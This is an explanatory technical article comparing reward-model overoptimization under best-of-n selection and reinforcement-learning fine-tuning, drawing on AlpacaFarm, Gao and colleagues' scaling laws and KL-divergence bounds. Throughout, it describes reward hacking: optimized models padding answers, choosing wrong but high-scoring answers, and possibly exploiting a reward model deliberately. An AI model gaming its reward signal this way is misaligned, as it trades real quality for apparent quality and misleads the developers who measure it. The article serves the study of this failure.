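# Overoptimization at inference time compared with overoptimization during training

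## What is overoptimization, and where can it happen?

Overoptimization means raising a score past the point where the quality it is meant to measure begins to get worse. In language and image models, the score usually comes from a reward model, a neural network that developers train to predict which outputs people will prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so an optimizer that pushes the score high enough ends up with outputs that score well because of the network's errors. Researchers also call this reward hacking. It can happen at inference time, while a trained model answers a prompt, if a procedure samples many outputs and uses the score to choose among them or steer them. It can also happen in training, when reinforcement learning (RL) changes the model's weights so that its outputs score higher.

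*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows overoptimization both at inference time and during training, using a single reward model. The team started from LLaMA 7B, a small open language model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and paid crowdworkers to choose the better of two of its answers. The crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time. The team fitted a reward model to such choices. They then drew 16 answers to each instruction and kept the one with the highest score. Separately, they trained the language model against the same score. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Picking the best of 16 raised the average to 565, and 40 steps of training raised it to 683.

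Some of the first jump in length may have another cause, since the team sampled the 16 candidates at a higher randomness setting than the other answers. But that setting stayed fixed as they varied the number of candidates, and the average length still rose from 479 characters with 4 candidates to 680 with 128, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

Human judges compared each system's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. They preferred the starting model's answer 44% of the time, the best-of-16 answer 51% and the trained model's answer 55%. Up to this point, optimization seems to have improved the answers, though the judges may have favored longer ones. But when asked who made Berlin, the starting model gave one uninformative sentence, while the trained model wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the city's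 mayor. With still more candidates or more training, the win rates fell. By 200 training steps, the average answer had shrunk back to 496 characters, so extra length alone doesn't explain the later damage.

In other data from the same year, longer answers account for nearly all of the rise in reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a similar model on WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments) and the reward rose, but only 2% of that rise remained when they compared answers of about the same length. The remaining share was 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

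### How a reward model is fitted, and where it errs

People are bad at giving an answer a number out of ten and much better at saying which of two answers they like more, so reward models learn from comparisons. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out from a statistician's point of view. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, with $r$ for the score:

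$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. Fitting means adjusting the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The network is normally a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score wouldn't change the probabilities, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

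The fit also constrains the scores only on the kind of answers that annotators saw, which typically come from the reference model, the model before optimization against the reward. On other outputs, the network extrapolates from whatever features predicted preferences in the training data. Length is an easy feature to pick up. In the training data that *RRM* (2024) examined, about 60% of the preferred answers were the longer of the pair. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy can depend heavily on this kind of imbalance. Their WebGPT reward model agreed with the human choice 61.5% of the time. After they rebalanced the comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often, a newly fitted reward model agreed only 52.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

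*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which longer answers are better throughout the training data. The reward model learns that longer is always better, which is false for answers longer than any in the data. Optimization then moves outputs towards those lengths because they get the highest scores.

Reward models have changed since then, but the problem remains. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They padded correct answers to school mathematics questions from about 171 words to 477 and checked whether each model still ranked them above a wrong answer. All five showed a bias related to length. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference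 for length, overcorrected and penalized padding, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long right one. Optimizing against those would presumably make answers too terse.

A bias of this kind affects both selection and training, since both take the score as given. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) corrected a reward model for length, and the answers the reward model selected from a pool became shorter, although the model that wrote them had not changed.

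### Proxy reward, gold reward and Goodhart's law

The proxy reward is the score that a method optimizes. The gold reward is whatever an experiment uses as its measure of true quality, which may be human judgement, a correct answer to a mathematics problem, or a larger reward model used in place of people. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model because human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then optimize a proxy as far as they liked and measure the gold reward at every stage.

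The general principle is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four effects that go under the name:

- Regressional: the proxy is true quality plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy score also chooses lucky noise.
- Extremal: optimization carries outputs into a region where the old relation between proxy and quality no longer holds.
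- Causal: proxy and quality went together for some indirect reason, and acting on the proxy breaks the link, as when someone pads an answer because informative answers tend to be long.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall in gold reward to the extremal effect. Simple noise makes the gains smaller than the proxy predicts, but it does not turn them into losses. The team did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. That judgement was about GPT-3 and should not be applied to later systems.

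The causal effect matters most for comparing inference with training. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute it to intervention, whereas selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal effects. Picking one of 16 answers is selection, because the model would have written all of them anyway, and among answers it writes naturally, longer ones still tend to be somewhat more informative. Training changes how the model writes answers and can teach it to pad them. On this reading, training can cause a failure that picking can't. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely and expect the causal effect under either method, where it would look much like ordinary noise.

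Singhal and colleagues ran a small test of the stricter reading, using length alone as the score in place of a reward model. Taking the longest of 8 answers on WebGPT gave a win rate of 48% against the starting model, which is no gain. Training towards a target length gave 56%, with answers that were shorter on average (118 tokens against 141). An ordinary learned reward model had given 58%. They suspect the gain from training towards a target length came from a penalty that kept the trained model close to its starting point, since the win rate fell to 53% without it. The judges were language models, themselves somewhat biased towards length, and a target length is a gentler goal than maximum length, but the result is still a reason not to assume that training must do worse with a bad proxy.

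### The methods as procedures

Best-of-n is the simplest inference-time optimization method. It draws n outputs independently from the reference model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Its only adjustable parameter is n. Best-of-n is a form of reranking, which means ordering candidates by a score, whatever their source. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the common pattern that performance first rises and then falls as n grows.

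Step-by-step search applies the score before a solution is complete. In mathematics, for example, a process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the whole. Beam search, one common version, draws several possible first steps, keeps the few that score best, draws continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete. Tree search can also return to a branch it had left. The scoring model is often called a verifier in this setting. Its scores determine which partial solutions are kept as well as which finished one is chosen, so a single wrong score near the beginning can discard every solution that would have followed.

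RL fine-tuning changes the model. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the usual goal, with $\pi$ for the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\hat r$ for the proxy reward, is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference model's. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, then average over outputs the trained model writes. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

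In a simplified PPO step, the current model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected score, and the update makes answers that score above the estimate more likely and the rest less likely. The algorithm clips the update so that no single step changes the probabilities by much. The updated model then answers the next batch. Dubois and colleagues used 512 answers per step, so their 40 steps used about 20,000 answers, or one pass through the training instructions.

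*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that, in its runs, answers under plain PPO grew close to the maximum length the model could generate, and a KL penalty kept them shorter.

In the ideal case, inference-time selection and training produce the same output distribution. The distribution that maximizes the penalized training objective is the reference model's own, with each output reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ (exponential tilting). *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) shows that a soft version of best-of-n, which samples from the n candidates with probabilities that favour high scores, approaches the same distribution as n grows. The paper states the result for an accurate reward, but the algebra works for any bounded score, including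 a bad one. So if selection and training degrade quality differently under the same proxy, the difference must come from how real runs depart from this ideal. Selection draws a finite number of candidates, and PPO does not land exactly on the optimum.

Most image generators are diffusion models. Developers train one by adding varying amounts of random noise to real pictures and teaching a network to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, often for a few dozen steps, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. Broad layout tends to settle first and fine detail last. The network receives the text prompt at every step, and a number called the guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt influences the result. All the methods above also apply to diffusion models. Developers can generate many pictures from different starting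 noise and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, score half-finished pictures and search among them, or fine-tune the network's weights.

### Differences in structure

Inference-time methods work on one prompt at a time and leave the weights unchanged. If best-of-16 turns out to favour padding, the operator can lower n, or switch it off and return to the reference model. However, every answer requires 16 times as much sampling. Training is done only once, and the PPO runs of Dubois and colleagues took under two hours on a single eight-GPU machine, but it changes the weights. A habit that earned reward on some prompts can then show up on any prompt, including ones that never appeared in training, and it remains after the reward model is gone. Undoing it means going back to an earlier copy of the model.

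Best-of-n and PPO also differ in how far they can move from the reference model. An answer that the reference model would write once in a million tries will almost never appear among 16 candidates, however highly the reward model would score it. Best-of-n therefore rarely exploits reward model errors that occur only on very unusual answers, but it also rarely finds good answers that are just as unusual. In PPO, each update starts from the model that the last one produced, so a slightly odd answer that scores well becomes more common, and odder ones then become likely enough to be sampled. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very locally around the initial model, while RL keeps moving away from it.

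### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing overoptimization at inference time with overoptimization during training requires the same reference model and proxy reward for both, and a measure of quality that neither method optimized. *AlpacaFarm* meets the first two conditions but meets the third only nominally, because its human judges shared the preference for longer answers that the proxy had learned from human choices. Those judges also put the trained 7B model slightly ahead of ChatGPT, with win rates of 55% and 53%, which Dubois and colleagues attribute to having told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. PPO's four-point lead over best-of-16 may also reflect answer length, and each win rate is uncertain by nearly two points.

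Using a large reward model as the gold standard has a related weakness, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Reward models resemble one another, so an error shared by the proxy and gold models will not show up. Problems with a checkable answer avoid this, but they cover only some of what people want from a model.

The amount of optimization each method applies also matters, but there is no common unit for comparing, for example, 16 candidates with 40 training steps. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence, the seemingly natural choice, to compare different methods, because they found that RL produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward.

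## How can the strength of different optimizers be compared?

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far an optimizer has gone, even though Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods with it. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and an optimized distribution of outputs $\pi$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

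which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose an optimizer simply throws away the worse half of the reference model's answers. Every remaining answer becomes twice as likely, so the KL divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only the best hundredth gives $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Replace each answer's score with its quantile $u$, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. If no two answers tie, the quantiles of randomly drawn answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n quantiles is below $u$ only if all n are, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's quantile has density $nu^{n-1}$. A single random answer has density 1. The ratio of the two is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging its logarithm over winners gives

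$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the last integral equals $-1/n$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same result with exponential variables in place of quantiles.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring a fresh reference answer |
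|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The last column is $n/(n+1)$, because a fresh answer beats the winner only if it is the best of all $n+1$ answers. The comparison is by proxy reward, not true quality.

The derivation does not depend on what the score measures. At the same n, an excellent reward model would give the same KL divergence as an arbitrary fixed number assigned to each text, although selecting by the arbitrary numbers would not improve quality.

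*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had for years treated as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model, is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing.

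The formula is inaccurate here because some candidates are identical. If the single most likely output has probability $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For an answer of several sentences, even the most likely wording may have a probability below one in a million, in which case the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats. The error can be large for one-word answers. It can also be large when a checker only passes or fails each answer, because all the passing answers tie.

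### A cap on what selection can return

Take any type of output that the reference model produces with probability $p$, such as answers containing a phrase that the reward model wrongly scores very highly. Best-of-n can return one only if at least one of the n candidates is of that type. All n candidates miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{best-of-}n\text{ returns the type}) \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

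However inaccurate the reward model is, best-of-n makes any given type of answer at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. If a type appears once in a million reference answers, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. Even at n = 60,000, the limit is about 6%.

RL fine-tuning has no such cap built in, because each update builds on the last and increases in probability multiply. Twenty doublings can raise an answer's probability from one in a million to nearly 1. A KL penalty discourages this, but how strongly depends on the developers' choice of $\beta$ and on how high the reward model's scores go. Mroueh points out that most reward models have no maximum score, because their last layer can output any number.

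Making a one-in-a-million type of output certain requires a KL divergence of at least $\log 10^6$, or 13.8 nats. Best-of-60,000 sampling doesn't reach that value, but a training run can because its KL divergence has no fixed limit.

### How much reward a given KL divergence allows

In full, exponential tilting, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

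To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective and rearrange. For any distribution $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $\pi$, and the KL divergence in the second can't be negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. No other distribution at the same distance from the reference model can have a higher average proxy reward, because it would then also do better on the objective than $\pi^*$.

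When the reference model's scores follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting moves the whole bell curve up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its width alone. The KL divergence of that move is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives the largest possible gain at a KL budget of $K$ nats:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Mroueh proves that the same ceiling applies to every method, as long as the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than Gaussian. Heavier tails raise the ceiling, and for one common family they add a term proportional to $K$ itself. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the ceiling for scores between 0 and $R_{\max}$, where the gain is at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{K/2}$.

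Best-of-n comes fairly close to the Gaussian ceiling. At n = 16, the KL divergence is 1.84 nats, which allows a gain of up to 1.92 standard deviations, and the highest of 16 Gaussian draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. At n = 60,000, the ceiling is 4.47 and the average gain is 4.27. Returns diminish quickly because doubling the ceiling requires four times the KL divergence, and each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats.

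Mroueh's inequality also limits decreases, and it applies to any score with suitable tails, including the gold reward. KL divergence therefore limits how much an optimizer can change quality, but doesn't determine whether quality improves. At 1.84 nats, the average gold reward could have risen or fallen by as much as 1.92 of its own standard deviations.

### How close best-of-n comes to tilting

Nobody can sample from the tilted distribution directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that choosing even one token correctly would require summing the reward-weighted probability of every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. RL approximates the tilted distribution by adjusting weights, while best-of-n does so by sampling and comes surprisingly close.

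Tilting and best-of-n both reweight the reference model's answers. Tilting multiplies an answer's probability by a constant times $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Best-of-n multiplies it by $nu^{n-1}$, or $n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$, where $u$ is the answer's reward quantile, so best-of-n is exponential tilting with $\log u$ as the score. The two methods therefore give exactly the same distribution if the reward is a linear function of $\log u$. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only case of exact agreement for rewards without ties. It requires rewards with a hard maximum and an exponential tail below it, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a learned reward model.

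*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compared best-of-n with the distribution that has the highest possible win rate at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n's win rate was always less than one percentage point lower, with the largest gap at n = 2. The comparison used the same reward to select responses and to decide which response won.

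Khalaf and colleagues get closer still by making the number of candidates random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number $N$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, samples $N+1$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. For rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the winner's reward is below $u$ with probability

$$u\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^{N}\big] = u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)},$$

and its density is $(1+\mu u)\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$. Averaging over $N$ has turned the power of $u$ into an exponential of $u$, which is the form that tilting has. In numerical checks, Best-of-Poisson needed at most 0.007 nats more than tilting to reach the same average reward. Ordinary best-of-n is not far behind. For uniform rewards at n = 4 the average is 0.8, which takes best-of-n 0.636 nats and tilting 0.617.

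Best-of-n and tilting also agree in another sense when outputs are long. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) considers a toy model that draws every token independently, with a reward that adds up over tokens. If n grows exponentially with the length of the output, the KL divergence between best-of-n and tilting, divided by the length, shrinks to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier ones. Best-of-n is still impractical for long texts, since a budget of 0.1 nats per token over just 100 tokens requires about 22,000 candidates.

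Best-of-n uses only the order of the candidates' scores, while tilting and PPO also use the distances between them. The Best-of-Poisson result obscures this difference because it uses uniform rewards. Researchers can make any reward without ties uniform by replacing scores with quantiles, but this removes all information about how far apart the scores were.

Suppose a reward model scores nearly all answers about the same but scores one odd type, which has a probability of one in a million, far above the rest. Best-of-16 returns the odd type at most 16 times in a million. Tilting the distribution to the same KL divergence as best-of-16, 1.84 nats, returns it in about one answer in six, or about 10,000 times as often. So even an ideal RL run can be far more exposed to a rare, extreme error in the reward model than best-of-n at the same KL divergence.

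### Why KL divergence can't rank different optimizers

Real RL runs also depart from the ideal. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways that don't affect the reward, which raises the KL divergence without raising the proxy or the gold reward. Suppose the reference model begins one answer in 20 with "Certainly", and training makes it begin every answer that way. This adds $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats, nearly as much as best-of-64, though the answers are otherwise the same. Small changes also add up, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. A change of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

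The opposite can also happen. A small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour a great deal within a small KL budget.

The two methods also move away from the reference model at very different rates. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadrupled the divergence. One way to understand this is to treat the square root of KL divergence as a distance. If every step covers about the same distance in about the same direction, the total distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that number. PPO limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version, which slows this growth but doesn't limit the total change since the start.

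On a plot of gold reward against KL divergence, PPO's gold reward rises and then falls more slowly than best-of-n's. The slower fall doesn't necessarily mean that RL is safer, because much of PPO's extra KL divergence may have nothing to do with the reward.

KL divergence is also harder to measure for a trained model than for best-of-n. For best-of-n, researchers calculate it from n, and the result is at worst too high. For a trained model, they have to estimate it from a limited sample of answers. Gui and colleagues warn that this is hard to do accurately, and that training with a KL penalty can exploit errors in the estimate. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization, using several methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Average answer length varied widely between the resulting models, but the estimated KL divergence did not reflect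 this. Some settings of the standard methods nearly doubled the length of the answers, which readers would notice immediately. A model trained to imitate best-of-8 reached the same win rate with little change in length.

KL divergence is still a reasonable way to compare runs of a single method, such as two PPO runs, but not to compare PPO with best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence when the method and the reward model stayed fixed.

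Using the chi-squared divergence instead would fix some of the problems but create others. It averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm, so it rises sharply when a rare output becomes common. Best-of-16 and the tilted distribution that returns a one-in-a-million type in one answer out of six both have a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is at most 7.3 for best-of-16, by Mroueh's formula $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, and about 27,000 for the tilted distribution. However, the chi-squared divergence still increases with changes that don't affect the reward, and it is even harder to estimate because a few very unlikely answers can account for almost all of it.

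### Proxy score, compute and reward queries

The proxy score is probably the best common scale for comparing best-of-n and RL, because both methods optimize it and measuring it only requires averaging over sampled answers. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods look much more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward than in plots of gold reward against KL divergence. Comparing the methods at equal proxy scores shows how much true quality each delivers for the same apparent improvement, which is close to what we want to know about overoptimization.

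Comparing RL and best-of-n by their average gain in proxy score has limits, even when both use the same reward model. Two methods with the same average gain can have different score distributions, for instance if one improves every answer a little and the other improves a few enormously. The comparison also works only over the range of gains that both methods can reach. If scores are Gaussian, best-of-n would need well over 100 million candidates per prompt to match an RL run that raises the proxy by six standard deviations, which is impractical. The proxy win rate is not a good substitute for average gain, because it is already 94% at n = 16 and barely distinguishes strong optimization from extreme optimization.

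Compute affects what a method costs to run, but it is a poor measure of optimization strength. The PPO run of Dubois and colleagues, described earlier, generated about 20,000 answers in 40 steps. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra answers for every prompt, so it passes that number after roughly 1,400 prompts, though it takes more prompts to match the run's total compute, which includes weight updates. Which method uses more compute therefore depends on how many people use the model, and this has no effect on how badly either one exploits the reward. Compute also varies with a method's efficiency. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing among short blocks of text, instead of whole answers, generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an n about ten times smaller.

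The number of reward queries, meaning the number of times a method scores an output with the reward model, seems a better measure, since each query is a chance to find an error in the reward model. But the comparison depends on whether queries are counted per prompt or in total. Best-of-16 makes 16 queries per prompt. The PPO run made about 20,000 in total but only about one per training instruction, and it needs none after training. Measured by total queries, best-of-60,000 on a single prompt searches three times as hard as the entire PPO run. However, PPO can apply what it finds on one prompt to every other prompt, while best-of-n starts over on each one.

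Although 50 candidates and 80 training steps have no common scale of effort, two methods can still be compared by the gold reward each reaches at its own best setting. For methods that work at inference time, Khalaf and colleagues call this setting the hacking threshold. Finding the best setting requires gold measurements, which developers often lack, so this comparison only shows how well each method does when it is stopped at the right point. Comparing methods at equal proxy scores is more useful for judging how much quality each loses when it isn't stopped there.

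## What happens when text models are optimized both ways against one reward model?

The most thorough comparison of best-of-n and RL under a single reward model is still the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used the prompts and models of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI. The reference model was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on human-written answers. It generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained each proxy on 90,000 of the 100,000 labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n and, separately, PPO with no KL penalty.

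To put the scores on a common scale, the team shifted each reward model's scores so that the reference model's answers averaged zero, and rescaled each proxy's scores to predict the gold model's preferences as well as possible. After optimization, the gap between the proxy and gold scores indicates how much of the apparent improvement is false.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a weak proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n selected these answers:

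| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer, a sponge, had the highest proxy score at n = 10, but longer, wrong answers scored higher as n grew. At n = 30,000, even the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, so its scores are not a reliable measure of truth. Results for single prompts are often this erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

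### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues described those curves with two formulas. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how fast the losses build up. Both constants differ between the two methods and can differ between proxies. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is also usually written $\beta$.

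The best-of-n curve has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gold reward falls back to the reference model's level at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice the distance of the peak. The RL curve has slope $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gold reward falls back to the reference model's level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is $e$ (about 2.7) times the distance of the peak.

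Measuring distance relative to the peak removes the constants. If $x$ is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, the share of the peak gain that remains is $x(2-x)$ for best-of-n and $x(1-\log x)$ for RL. All best-of-n curves therefore have one shape and all RL curves have another:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n, share of peak gain | RL, share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
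| 0.25 times | 75% | 85% |
| 1 times | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 83% | 92% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. RL looks more forgiving on that scale, but best-of-n looks more forgiving when we count training steps and candidates instead. Suppose best-of-n peaks at n = 32, which is 2.5 nats. It loses all its gains at four times that KL divergence, 10 nats, which takes about 60,000 candidates, or almost 2,000 times the best number. In PPO without a KL penalty, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that peaks after 100 steps would lose all its gains after about 270. This rough calculation from approximate fits suggests that it is much easier to train for too long by mistake than to draw far too many candidates.

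The best-of-n law has the stronger support. The team chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the new data followed the prediction.

The RL law has a known flaw at the start of training, where its slope is infinite. The team tried formulas without this problem, but one extrapolated much worse and others needed an extra constant. At $d = 1$, the logarithm is zero, so the gold reward equals $\alpha$ whatever the value of $\beta$. Because the team found that a single $\alpha$ worked for proxies of every size, the law, taken literally, implies that a tiny reward model and a large one give the same gold reward at 1 nat. It also implies that the large one does better beyond that point and the tiny one does better before it. The tiny one's early advantage is implausible and probably another sign that the law fails near the start of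 training.

Both laws describe only the gold reward. The team could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score under either method, though the score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

### Gold reward at the same proxy score

Best-of-n and RL look much alike in plots of gold reward against proxy score, but Gao and colleagues report two differences that are not in their list of main results. First, RL starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so early on it needs a bigger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n does to reach the same gold score. Second, RL peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

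For a small gain in proxy score, best-of-n improves real quality more than RL does. If developers can measure real quality and stop each method at its peak, RL reaches the higher quality. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell which case applies, because that score keeps rising after real quality has peaked under either method.

These differences come from one set of experiments. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends. They also cut off the plotted RL curves at a proxy score of 1.6, so the plot shows little about how the two methods compare under much stronger optimization.

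### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize with either method. As they grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of their size. Under the RL law, the position of the gold reward's peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so modest changes in $\beta$ can move the peak substantially. If a better reward model raised the ratio from 2 to 3 while $\alpha$ stayed the same, the peak would move from 7.4 nats to about 55, and the gold reward there would be 81% higher.

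Training the proxy on more data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684 and no improvement in gold reward, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a much better gold reward. The team also found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to best-of-n, whether the loss comes from more parameters or more data.

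The size of the optimized model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. There was no sign that the larger model found the reward model's errors faster, as a more capable model might be expected to. The team tested only two sizes, and both models are very weak by current standards.

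### Curves from human judges

Two earlier OpenAI projects compared the methods using human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used PPO with a range of KL penalties to optimize the models lightly, moderately or heavily against the same reward model. People then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

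The worst overoptimization happened far from the reward model's training data. One of the heavily optimized models had moved 250 nats from the reference model, whereas the team's final models moved 14 to 18. Only about 2,600 of the roughly 47,000 comparisons used to fit this reward model included a summary from an RL-trained model, and that model had moved just 1.8 nats.
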